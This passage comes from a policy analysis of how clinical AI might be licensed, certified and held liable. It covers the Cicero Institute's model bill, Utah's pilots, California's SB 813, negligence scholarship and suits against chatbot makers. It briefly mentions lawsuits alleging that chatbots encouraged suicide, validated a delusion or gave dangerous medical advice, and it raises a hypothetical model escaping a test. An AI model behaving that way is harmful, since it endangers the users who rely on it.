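The most detailed attempt to turn staged licensing into law is the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. Version 2.0 of the bill came out in August 2026. Version 2.1 followed on 25 September with the same main provisions, judging by Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

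The Cicero Institute argues that patients already use consumer health apps that nobody oversees, and that people who wait months for a specialist are being harmed now. In its summary of the act, it says the choice is between unregulated use outside the health system and regulated use inside it. The idea has precedents in nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also gained their roles through supervised practice.

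Under the act, the licence belongs to a company rather than a program. The company becomes a new kind of health care provider and owes a professional duty of care to any patient who reasonably relies on its service. This improves on the present confusion because an injured patient would know whom to sue.

Whether a company needs a licence depends on how independently its software acts and how serious the patient's condition is. High blood pressure is a chronic condition, and the blood-pressure system acts alone, so its operator would need a licence for fully autonomous AI. A product that only suggested how patients should manage their blood pressure would generally be exempt, on the theory that the patient decides. This distinction is weak because many patients would follow the suggestion, and the FDA, under the approach in its August paper, would judge such advice by its substance.

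A state licence also wouldn't remove the need for FDA authorisation where federal law requires it. The act calls autonomous clinical AI a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device", and one class of licence covers services that don't rely on FDA clearance. But a state can't change the federal definition of a device, and the act disclaims authority to permit what federal law expressly prohibits.

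### Two years, or less

Every new applicant starts with a provisional licence, normally for at least two years. During that time the division director, the state official in charge of licensing, may limit the number of patients, the places served or the conditions treated. The director may also require physicians to review a set number of cases before the software acts alone. These tools are sensible, but the act doesn't require the director to use any of them.

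It also contains two ways around them. A company can apply for a full licence early, with no minimum number of cases or months, if it has "clearly demonstrated" that it meets the benchmarks. And limits on patient numbers, geography or site don't apply to consenting patients in several high-need groups, provided that a physician refers them or attests to their need. Those groups include people with several chronic conditions and people who live where health professionals are scarce. The institute presumably wants to help those with the fewest alternatives. But hospitals usually give the most complicated patients to their most experienced doctors, whereas this exemption would let a system still on trial treat any number of them.

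The director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if it needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the 30-day deadline, the application counts as complete. If the director then misses the decision deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence once one of its officials swears that it meets the minimum requirements for safety, insurance and reporting. A company could therefore start treating patients after 120 days without anyone in the state government having read its application.

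In version 2.0 the automatic licence lasts for 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first. The applicant's oath is not evidence that the software works, although an official who swears falsely risks a perjury charge. Regulators do sometimes delay applications for years, but refunding the fee or letting a court order the state to decide would be a safer remedy. Bressman told Penn LDI that states experimenting with licences should set clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms", and an automatic licence comes close to letting developers do that.

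### A benchmark without a number

To obtain a full licence, the company must show that its system performs at least as well as human providers. The act requires the director to publish benchmarks that "meet or exceed the performance of a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The benchmarks may include clinical tests, error rates, results for subgroups of patients and real-world outcomes.

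Courts use the idea of a reasonably prudent provider to judge a single act, and nobody can measure that provider's error rate. If the phrase is taken literally, such a provider never breaches the standard of care, so a system would have to commit no breaches, which no real doctor manages over a career. If it means an ordinary doctor, the system would pass as long as it committed breaches no more often than ordinary doctors do. For the blood-pressure system, the looser reading could allow scores more dangerous renewals a year.

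The act doesn't choose between them or specify how many cases a company must submit, how confident the director must be in the results, how much worse than a human a system may be on one kind of error if it is better on another, or who marks the answers. The director may accept accreditation by an independent body but doesn't have to require it. Some of this belongs in regulations, since a legislature can't set an error rate for every specialty, but nobody seems to have the numbers ready. At a conference that Tanner covered, Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95 per cent accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80, or 70, and said, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

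A director who did choose a demanding number might struggle to adopt it. Any general rule or benchmark that creates a material new barrier to entry, or materially restricts what licensed companies may do, needs six votes from a nine-member advisory board. The governor appoints the members and can remove them at any time. Four are health professionals, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as AI, ethics or health administration. Those four experts could therefore block a safety rule that all five other members supported.

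The director must also produce substantial evidence of a risk to patients and show that the rule is the least restrictive way to deal with it. For a new kind of system, much of that evidence would come from using it on patients. The institute wants to stop doctors from using safety as an excuse to keep out competitors, a reasonable worry about any profession that helps write its own rules. But the two-thirds requirement applies only to rules that restrict AI companies, so loosening a benchmark is easier than tightening one.

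### Insurance, damages and records

Companies would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients. The act's example is $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, which is typical for a single American doctor. Three serious injuries could exhaust that coverage for a system handling 200,000 renewals a year, so whether the insurance is adequate depends largely on how the director adjusts for scale. The company must also post a bond of at least $50,000 and keep insurance in place for claims that arrive after it closes.

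During the provisional period, the act would cap damages for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering, at an amount each state would set. The cap wouldn't apply to gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct, and patients could still recover all their medical costs and lost earnings. It would most affect people without earnings to lose. If a dangerous prescription renewal disabled a retired woman, for example, much of her claim could be for losses that the act caps. Patients would be told about the cap before an autonomous system treated them, but those who couldn't get another appointment would have little choice but to accept it.

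Each autonomous service must also name a physician as its medical director to oversee its safety procedures. That role alone doesn't make the physician liable for what the software does, provided that the company acts "within the scope of this Act". But under another part of the act, the company must meet the standard of care, among other conditions, to be within its authorised scope of practice. A patient's lawyer could therefore argue that a negligent renewal was outside the scope, and that the physician had no protection in the very situation that called for it. The drafters probably didn't intend that, but a court would have to decide.

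Companies must keep a copy of every version of their software for two years, including its instructions and decision rules, so that the state can investigate mistakes. The act exempts components that the company can't access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. If the blood-pressure system ran on a model rented from another company, investigators could recover the system's instructions but perhaps not the model itself. Version 2.0 doesn't specify whether replacing that model would require a new licence.

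Finally, if a company already held an unrestricted licence for a similar service in another state, a state that passed the act would usually have to license it without a new provisional period. The director could refuse if the other state's rules were materially less protective of patients. Without this exception, one state's generous reading of "reasonably prudent" could spread to the rest.

### Idaho and Iowa

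Legislators in two states introduced earlier versions in March 2026, and neither became law. Idaho's House Bill 945 appeared on 25 March and was listed for the House Business Committee two days later, according to BillTrack50's *ID H0945* (2026). The Idaho Legislature's final list of bills shows that it was still with that committee when the session ended.

An Iowa House subcommittee recommended House Study Bill 766 on 24 March, and LegiPlex's *Iowa House Bill HSB766* (2026) records no later action. Only a Cicero lobbyist spoke in favor of the bill, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). A lobbyist for independent physicians objected that a trained human should act as a safety check while the models are so new.

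Opposition also came from people who wanted less regulation. Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, scored the Idaho bill minus six for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group. He objected to the new board, the fees, the fines of up to $10,000 and the need for state permission to enter the market. The institute calls its act pro-innovation, but a company that currently offers health advice without a licence could see it as a burden. Still, a member of ALEC, an organisation of state legislators that circulates model bills, submitted a version as a draft policy titled the *Clinical AI Services Act*, and Nonalgorithmic expects more licensing bills in 2027.

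### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, accepts much of the reasoning behind staged licensing but objects to licensing AI as a practitioner. In its governance framework of 13 October 2026, the AMA wrote that "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). The AMA uses the word "licensure" in the framework, but explains in a footnote that it means permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine".

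In November the AMA publicised a new policy in an article headed *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. In a press release, it distinguished AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine.

That distinction is useful, although doctors have an obvious financial interest in it, just as AI companies have one in the Cicero act. A medical licence covers a very wide range of work because it assumes a doctor's broad training. Software lacks that training, so permission for one function at a time makes more sense. Titles also affect how much patients trust what they hear. Idaho and Tennessee have barred chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

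The AMA is closer to Bressman's team than the argument over the word suggests, because the team's licence would also list approved functions, patients and degrees of independence. The AMA's disagreement with the Cicero Institute is more serious. Nonalgorithmic points out that a medical board can question a doctor about a decision and discipline her for it. Under the act, the state can fine the company or take away its licence, but software made the decision, and the one physician the act requires is not automatically liable. The AMA's approach doesn't settle how much evidence is enough either, since "earned through evidence" could mean 50 cases or 50,000.

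### Utah's pilots

Utah has gone beyond proposals by letting companies test AI prescribing under state supervision. Doctronic, a telehealth company, began in January 2026 with prescription renewals for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. Politico reported at the time that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could act alone. The company had given the state data from 500 urgent-care cases, in which its software's treatment plans matched doctors' 99.2 per cent of the time.

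That result is less relevant to drug renewals than it sounds, because urgent-care patients usually arrive with a complaint, whereas a patient renewing a drug may feel well while it is harming her. Lisinopril, for example, can raise potassium to a dangerous level with few symptoms, and only a blood test would show it. A system could handle sore throats very well and still renew lisinopril for a patient whose last potassium test was two years ago.

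Utah's Medical Licensing Board made a similar objection in April. It recommended suspending the pilot pending further discussion, because it considered a renewal a clinical decision that requires reassessing the patient. If the board is right, the state should test whether Doctronic's system detects when a patient needs a blood test or a visit, as well as whether it copies the old prescription correctly.

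The pilot continued, but Tanner reported that in November a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. The pilot can therefore show how often practitioners accept the system's proposals, which is useful if they check each one properly, but not yet what happens when nobody checks.

A second pilot began on 5 October, with an AI from Nolla Health that issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens:

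| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This is a good place to begin because a poor choice will more often cause a rash than a death. It is also the kind of narrow function that the AMA has in mind. However, the steps are based on the number of patients rather than the error rate, and even after 500 patients without a serious error, the true rate could be as high as about one in 170. A company whose physician rejected ten of the first 100 prescriptions should not advance on the same schedule as one whose physician rejected none. The state could fix this by setting a maximum number of rejections for each step and restarting the count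 when the company changes the model.

For the blood-pressure system, the same schedule would be much too quick, because it would reach its 500th patient on the first day.

### An AI law firm in England

England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has licensed an AI service without creating a new kind of licence. In May 2025 it announced that it had authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system can draft a polite reminder, a formal demand and the documents for a claim.

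Before authorising the firm, the SRA checked how it would review the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also asked about invented law, which the firm deals with by not letting the system propose case law. The system takes each step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as any other firm.

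These are checks on how the firm is run. The SRA announced no examination score, error rate or comparison with human solicitors, so its authorisation doesn't show how often Garfield's documents contain mistakes that a competent solicitor would have avoided. Client approval is limited protection against such mistakes, because a plumber chasing an unpaid bill may not know that a claim form names the wrong company. But the plumber can complain to the firm, a solicitor is accountable for what the software does, and an insurer covers them both. A patient of the Cicero Institute's licensed provider would have the company and its insurer, but no clinician accountable for the decision.

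## The view that independent certifiers should vouch for AI in return for legal protection

Under the Cicero Institute's act, a company could get a provisional licence just because the state did not review its application in time. Supporters of private certification expect governments to remain short of time and expertise for as long as AI keeps changing quickly. They want the state to approve expert organisations to test AI systems, and to give a company some protection when an injured person sues if its system has passed.

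The main American advocate of this view is Fathom, a nonprofit that calls the certifiers independent verification organisations. Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation* reports that the approach is modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified electrical products for more than a century.

Fathom argues for legal protection because, in a lawsuit, a jury without technical training decides what reasonable care was, and only after someone has been hurt. By then the field may have changed so much that the verdict offers little guidance to other companies. Fathom wants experts to define reasonable care in advance and keep the definition up to date. A certifier that employed pharmacists and engineers could rewrite its tests for the blood-pressure system the same week researchers discovered a new drug interaction. The prospect of legal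 protection would give the company a reason to open its records.

### California's SB 813

Fathom sponsored SB 813, a California bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. The bill began in 2025 with very strong protection for companies and lost most of it over 18 months.

| Version | Who would approve certifiers | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
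| May 2025 | Attorney General | Court presumes that the developer took reasonable care until it accepts contrary evidence |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new commission | No protection for passing, but failing a standard would not by itself create liability |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticised the first version with an example. A company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, because neither intended the death. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might later help show intent. It also noted that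 Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself. McNerney agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption.

The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) reports that the last big amendments, on 24 August, removed the commission and the state safety standards it would have written. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency has another year to decide who qualifies as a certifier.

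The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is modest and doesn't require any company to have an audit. The audits it defines examine the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so the blood-pressure system's operator could pass one without anybody counting dangerous renewals. The clause on lawsuits refers to the fact that someone performed an audit, whatever its result, so a patient's lawyer could presumably use an unfavourable one.

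The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the bill did not specify who would identify the standards for these audits. The group also expected companies to buy audits to protect themselves from liability once courts had to consider them. That seems likely, though an audit bought for that reason could still find a fault.

### One injury under different rules

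Suppose the blood-pressure system renews lisinopril for a 70-year-old woman a week after a blood test showed dangerously high potassium. Her heart stops, and she survives with brain damage. The company had updated the software that imports lab results and skipped its usual check of the update. It was careless but meant no harm. A state-approved certifier had tested the system for medication errors, and the system's certificate was in force.

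Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the company would win by showing the court its certificate. The skipped check wouldn't matter, because it isn't evidence of intent. A clinic that used the system would also win. The state could withdraw the certifier's approval, but the patient would recover nothing from the company, the clinic or the certifier. Under the Cicero act's cap on damages, she could at least have recovered her medical costs and lost earnings.

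Under the May 2025 version, the judge starts by presuming that the developer took reasonable care. The patient's lawyers produce the record of the skipped check. If the judge accepts that the record contradicts the presumption, the case continues much like any other negligence claim. The developer's gain is limited because a claimant has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption would help the developer most if the patient had no direct evidence of what had gone wrong inside the company.

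The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* also contains a "rebuttable presumption", but a much stronger one. The patient would have to show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not", that the company had caused her injury by doing something on a list, such as acting recklessly, misleading the certifier or breaking a promise to it. Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. If the company failed to check an update, she could win if it had promised the certifier that it would check every one, but she would probably lose if it had not.

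Under the California law as signed, the jury hears about both the audit and the skipped check and decides how much weight to give each. The Consumer Attorneys of California say courts could already do this without a statute. Connecticut's version of the rule is narrower. A certificate counts only if its state-approved scope covers the kind of harm that occurred, and a company cannot rely on the certificate if it acted recklessly or ignored a correction the certifier required.

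Treating a certificate as evidence rather than a full defence makes sense because a certificate only limits how often breaches occur. A full defence could defeat a patient's claim because the system performs well on average, even if it breached the standard in that patient's case. But weaker protection gives companies less reason to pay for testing, and if no company joins a voluntary scheme, it will produce no evidence.

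### Which states took up the idea

Pluribus News reported that legislators in at least four states had introduced certification bills. Virginia enacted only a study requirement, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, which requires a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a system of independent verification is feasible. Ohio's bill was still in its first committee in January, according to the Ohio Legislature's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*.

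The Connecticut General Assembly went furthest with *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), under which the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot with up to five certifiers. The section governing the pilot takes effect in October 2027, and the pilot ends in March 2031. Certifiers must reassess a system after any material change to its training data, setting or intended use, which is stricter than an annual review.

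The Connecticut act gives certifiers a larger role than Fathom describes, which is to check whether companies meet safety goals set by the state. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, measurements and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Officials would therefore have to judge whether one dangerous renewal in 1,000 is acceptable, even though the reason for using private certifiers was that government has too few people who can do that.

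Illinois took a different approach in July by requiring audits of the largest AI developers. DLA Piper (2026) calls the state's law the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. The auditors check whether a developer follows the law's rules on catastrophic risks. Under a federal bill from the same month, outlined in Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed certifiers would assess the very largest developers. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so fifty patients harmed by separate mistaken renewals would probably not count.

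### What health accreditors examine

Hospitals can already get accreditation or guidance on AI. Haywood's *Setting the Standard* surveys the main programmes, which mostly examine people and procedures.

| Body | What it offers | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| URAC, a health care accreditor | A national AI programme, launched in September 2025 | How an organisation that develops or uses AI manages it |
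| Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, with the Coalition for Health AI | Guidance on responsible use | A hospital's procedures for choosing, monitoring and reporting on AI tools |
| DirectTrust | Certification based on a federal risk-management framework | How an organisation manages AI risks |
| American Board of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine | Certification of individuals | Whether a clinician understands what AI can and cannot do |

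The Coalition for Health AI also publishes a template for developers to describe a product's uses and limits. The disclosure is useful, but it comes from the developer rather than an independent certifier.

Good procedures protect patients. A hospital that followed the Joint Commission's guidance would have someone responsible for noticing that the blood-pressure system had stopped reading results from one laboratory. But a hospital could have an excellent committee and still buy a system that makes too many dangerous errors. None of these programmes certifies a particular system.

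### What an insurance premium shows

An insurer pays when it misjudges a system, so it has a better reason than most certifiers to look for faults. Some insurers avoid the risk, and since January 2026 they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover using standard policy wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for much of the American industry. Others, such as Armilla, which began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assess a model before insuring it. Armilla pays if the model's performance later deteriorates. Munich Re likewise examines how a developer built and tested a model before guaranteeing the model's performance.

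Insurance against deterioration compares a system's results with its own earlier results, so a system that starts out worse than a competent doctor and doesn't get worse would never trigger a payment.

Liability cover is more relevant, but its price is still weak evidence of the breach rate. Suppose an insurer charges the blood-pressure company $400,000 a year and expects to pay an average of $200,000 per successful claim. It must expect no more than about two successful claims a year. The system could still issue 150 dangerous renewals, because most might cause no lasting injury and many injured patients never sue. A low premium could also reflect a low limit on payouts.

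Legal protection would make the insurance premium an even weaker indicator of a system's safety. If a certificate were a complete defence, the insurer would pay almost nothing in claims and could charge very little, however dangerous the system was. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* lists easier access to insurance among the rewards for certification. A discount on the premium would be good evidence of safety only if injured patients could still sue.

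### Certifiers that depend on their clients

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. Credit rating agencies are the best-documented example. Bond issuers pay an agency to rate their bonds and can take the next one to a rival. From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. It later downgraded 83 per cent of those given that rating in 2006, according to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The commission blamed pressure from paying clients and the pursuit of market share, but also faulty models, too few staff and weak public oversight.

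California's law lets a certifier charge the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That rule would not remove the conflict of interest seen with rating agencies. A certifier that fails the blood-pressure system still collects its fee this year but may lose the company's business next year. Strong legal protection would increase the pressure to pass systems, because a certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth far more to a company than a seal on its website.

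Client fees don't always corrupt a certifier. Underwriters Laboratories had early backing from fire insurers, who lost money when a certified product burned down a building they insured. An AI certifier would need similar backing from someone who loses money when a certified system causes harm. If certification gave a full defence against liability, injured patients would bear that loss instead.

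Reformers have proposed four main remedies.

Accreditation means that an outside body checks a certifier's staff, methods and independence, as already happens in many product industries. The Business Software Alliance wanted California to require something similar, plus a minimum level of experience, but the law leaves the criteria to the agency. Few AI auditors have a long record to examine. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter from industry groups that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

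**Audits of certifiers.** Since the financial crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had to examine every registered credit rating agency each year. The first version of SB 813 would have had certifiers audit their own independence. California and Connecticut now require annual reports and allow a certifier to be suspended, but neither law requires the state to retest a sample of certified systems, which would be the most direct way to catch a lenient certifier.

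**Liability for certifiers.** In 2010, Congress made credit rating agencies liable as experts when a bond's offering documents quoted their ratings. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them, new sales of some bonds stalled, and the SEC waived the rule that required a rating in the documents. Small AI certifiers might also refuse to certify anything if one patient's lawsuit could bankrupt them, so certifier liability probably needs a cap or compulsory insurance.

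If a public body chooses the certifier, a company can't shop for a lenient one. The US Senate voted for such a system for some credit ratings in 2010, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the system. Better evidence comes from Gujarat, in India, where the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the auditors who measure factory pollution. Normally, factories hired their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

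The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment alone may not have caused the improvement. It is also easier to remeasure a smokestack's emissions than to recheck a medical judgment. A state could still copy the whole package for AI by collecting the fee from the company, picking a certifier at random and having a second certifier regrade some of the cases. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has proposed one part of this package, pooled funding for evaluators of advanced AI. The California and Connecticut laws don't require any of it.

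## The view that courts should judge each harm afterwards

A randomly assigned certifier would have less reason to be lenient, but it could still report only how a system performed on the cases it tested. Some people would rather leave the question to the courts, because they think the standard of care depends on the circumstances and no certificate can settle in advance whether someone met it. For example, renewing lisinopril without a recent potassium test is careless if there is a laboratory down the corridor, but it may be the best choice for a patient who has run out of tablets in a flooded town. A certifier would have to anticipate the flood, while a jury could hear evidence about it afterwards.

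Supporters of this view also expect liability to make AI safer. A company that only has to pass a test will fix the errors that the test covers. If it also has to pay for injuries it carelessly causes, it has a reason to look for dangers that the test's designers didn't foresee, because an injured patient can sue over any of them. Judges can also apply existing law to a new technology from the day it appears, without waiting for a legislature to act.

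### A qualified defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Most legal scholars who write about AI have preferred a stricter rule, such as making developers pay for injuries even when they took every reasonable precaution.

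He thinks negligence suits these models because they do many things. The duty to take reasonable care applies to a chatbot, a coding agent or a model that nobody has sold yet. If a company's carelessness lets a model escape from a test and cause damage, the victim could sue for negligence, whereas product liability might not apply because there was no sale. Negligence also takes account of benefits that the developer doesn't get paid for. A company that gives free medical advice to people without a doctor earns little from the lives it saves. If it had to pay for every injury regardless of fault, it might withdraw the service.

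Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has two gaps, because courts rarely let people claim for carelessness that causes only financial or only emotional harm. In one of his examples, an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and the customer has no negligence claim against the developer. The gap for financial harm could also matter a great deal for legal AI. A client can sue a lawyer over a missed filing deadline under the malpractice exception, but a court might not extend that exception to a software company. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care that a model doesn't do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. That would cover the fraud, though probably not the missed deadline. He also suggests a duty based on people's clear expectations of safety, which might cover both.

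The other gap is that carelessness inside an AI company is hard to prove. Outside experts are scarce, and many of those who test advanced models used to work for the developers or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule, similar to one that many states use for defective products. A claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, could go to the jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would then have to prove that it had been careful.

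He disagrees, however, that liability reliably makes developers look for risks. It can discourage them from looking, because an internal report that a system ignores some laboratory results would be excellent evidence for an injured patient's lawyer, and a company that never investigates has no such report to hand over. Legislatures could reduce this problem by adding extra damages when a developer had failed to investigate or to hire independent evaluators, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough. Although he defends negligence law, he concludes that developers also need regulation before harm occurs.

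### One wrong prescription and four claims

Suppose a hospital uses a version of the blood-pressure system that proposes renewals for a doctor to approve. An outside laboratory changes the format of its reports, and the system can no longer read them. It misses a result showing dangerously high potassium in a 70-year-old woman and proposes renewing her lisinopril, which a doctor approves within seconds. Two weeks later the woman's heart stops, and she survives with brain damage. Nurses had already told the hospital twice that this laboratory's results were missing from the system's summaries.

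She could bring four claims.

| Claim | What the jury judges | What she must prove, besides injury and cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The doctor's conduct | A competent doctor would have checked her potassium and stopped the drug |
| Negligence by the hospital | The conduct of those who chose and monitored the system | A careful hospital would have acted on the nurses' reports |
| Negligence by the developer | The conduct of those who designed, tested and maintained the system | A careful developer would have prevented or caught the fault |
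| Product liability | Mainly the software itself | The software is legally a product, and it had a defect |

For each claim she must also show that the fault caused her injury. If she was still taking tablets from her old prescription when her heart stopped, the renewal made no difference. Her lawyers would have to argue that, with proper care, someone would have stopped the drug altogether.

The malpractice claim is fairly strong because the potassium result was in the patient's record, where the doctor could have read it. Selbst (2020) explains in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that the law expects doctors to understand their tools well enough to use them with due care. He opposes shifting all the responsibility to manufacturers because professionals could then escape their duties by buying a more advanced computer.

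But Selbst also argues that AI could make negligence law fail injured people, mainly because users often can't foresee a system's errors. Suppose the hospital's software had instead used hundreds of measurements to predict that this patient could safely skip her potassium test. If the prediction was wrong, the doctor might have had no way to tell it from thousands of correct ones. A careful doctor would have done the same, so the patient would lose her lawsuit. Selbst worries that AI could reduce the total number of injuries while leaving the remaining victims without compensation. He adds that people's ability to supervise machines is limited, that software brings new security weaknesses, and that its errors may harm some groups more than others.

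His argument is strongest for tools that find patterns no person can see, and weaker when a system gives a reason that a doctor can check, such as a potassium level and the date of the test. It is also weaker against developers than against doctors, because a developer can measure how often its system fails and can foresee that some patients will be hurt, even though it may not know which ones.

In the second claim, the patient could hold the hospital responsible in two ways. If the hospital employs the doctor, it would normally have to pay for the doctor's negligence. In many states it can also be liable for its own carelessness in running the service, and the nurses' reports would be the best evidence of that. Without them, the patient would have to show that a careful hospital would have discovered the fault itself.

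The third claim depends on records that only the developer has. Her lawyers could demand its test results and error reports, then ask an expert whether a careful company would have checked for unreadable laboratory reports. The developer would probably reply that a doctor made the final decision. That argument worked in an Alabama case over a patient's death after the use of a heart-screening tool. The software developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left medical decisions to doctors, according to Axios' *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026). California bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but a developer there can still blame the doctor.

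For the fourth claim, she would first have to persuade the court that software is a product and not a service. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly resolved this. She would then have to prove one of three kinds of defect, which Selbst describes:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, as when one soda bottle in a batch explodes. Copies of software are normally identical, so this would rarely help her.
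- A design defect exists, under one common test, if a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect.
- A failure to warn means that the company didn't give adequate notice of a danger. For products that doctors prescribe, warning the doctor is usually enough.

The design claim looks promising. The developer could have made the system refuse any renewal when it found no potassium result from the past year. This would have cost little and sent her request back to the doctor. The claim would be much harder to prove if the system had read every result correctly but made a rare error of judgment that no known design could prevent.

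If several defendants were at fault, the jury might divide the damages among them, but each has an incentive to blame the others. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in Medical Brief, warns that contracts can complicate this further by shifting liability between parties.

### The AMA's plan for dividing liability

In a brief on 29 October 2026, the AMA proposed separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and health care organisations (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). In the AMA's view, doctors can't be the safeguard against every harmful error when they have little say in how companies build AI or how hospitals install it (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).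 Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover another's legal losses, so a small clinic that signed one could end up paying for a fault in software it was never allowed to inspect.

The AMA went further in November, when, according to Axios, it called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when AI injures a patient even though they used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits, and hospitals, insurers and others that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for the harmful errors that result. An earlier AMA policy, reported by Nashville Medical News, would similarly have given all applicable liability to whoever required the use of AI. It would also have made developers of autonomous clinical systems accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

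It is reasonable to make those who control a risk pay for it, and no doctor could have repaired the system's handling of laboratory reports. But the phrase "as intended" is difficult to apply. If the hospital intended doctors to open the patient's record before approving a renewal, this doctor misused the system and would have no protection. If it intended them to approve hundreds of renewals an hour from a one-line summary, she used the system as intended.

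A legislature could also leave patients worse off by adopting only the part that protects doctors. The developer could then cite a licence agreement that left decisions to the doctor, as in Alabama, and the doctor could cite her legal protection, so the patient might be unable to recover damages from either.

### Chatbots with no doctor involved

People who get advice directly from a chatbot have no supervising doctor to sue, so their cases test the developer's own responsibility. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its companion chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims and let her pursue product liability for defects in the app. Ramakrishnan takes the ruling as some evidence that people injured by egregious chatbot behaviour can already get a negligence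 claim to a jury. But the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether anyone had been careless.

More suits against OpenAI followed. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself, sued in August 2025, and seven more suits were filed on one day that November. In December a bank sued over a man who killed his mother, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

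Other claims involve medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The case closest to a wrong prescription concerns a woman with epilepsy who died. Her parents allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another suit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

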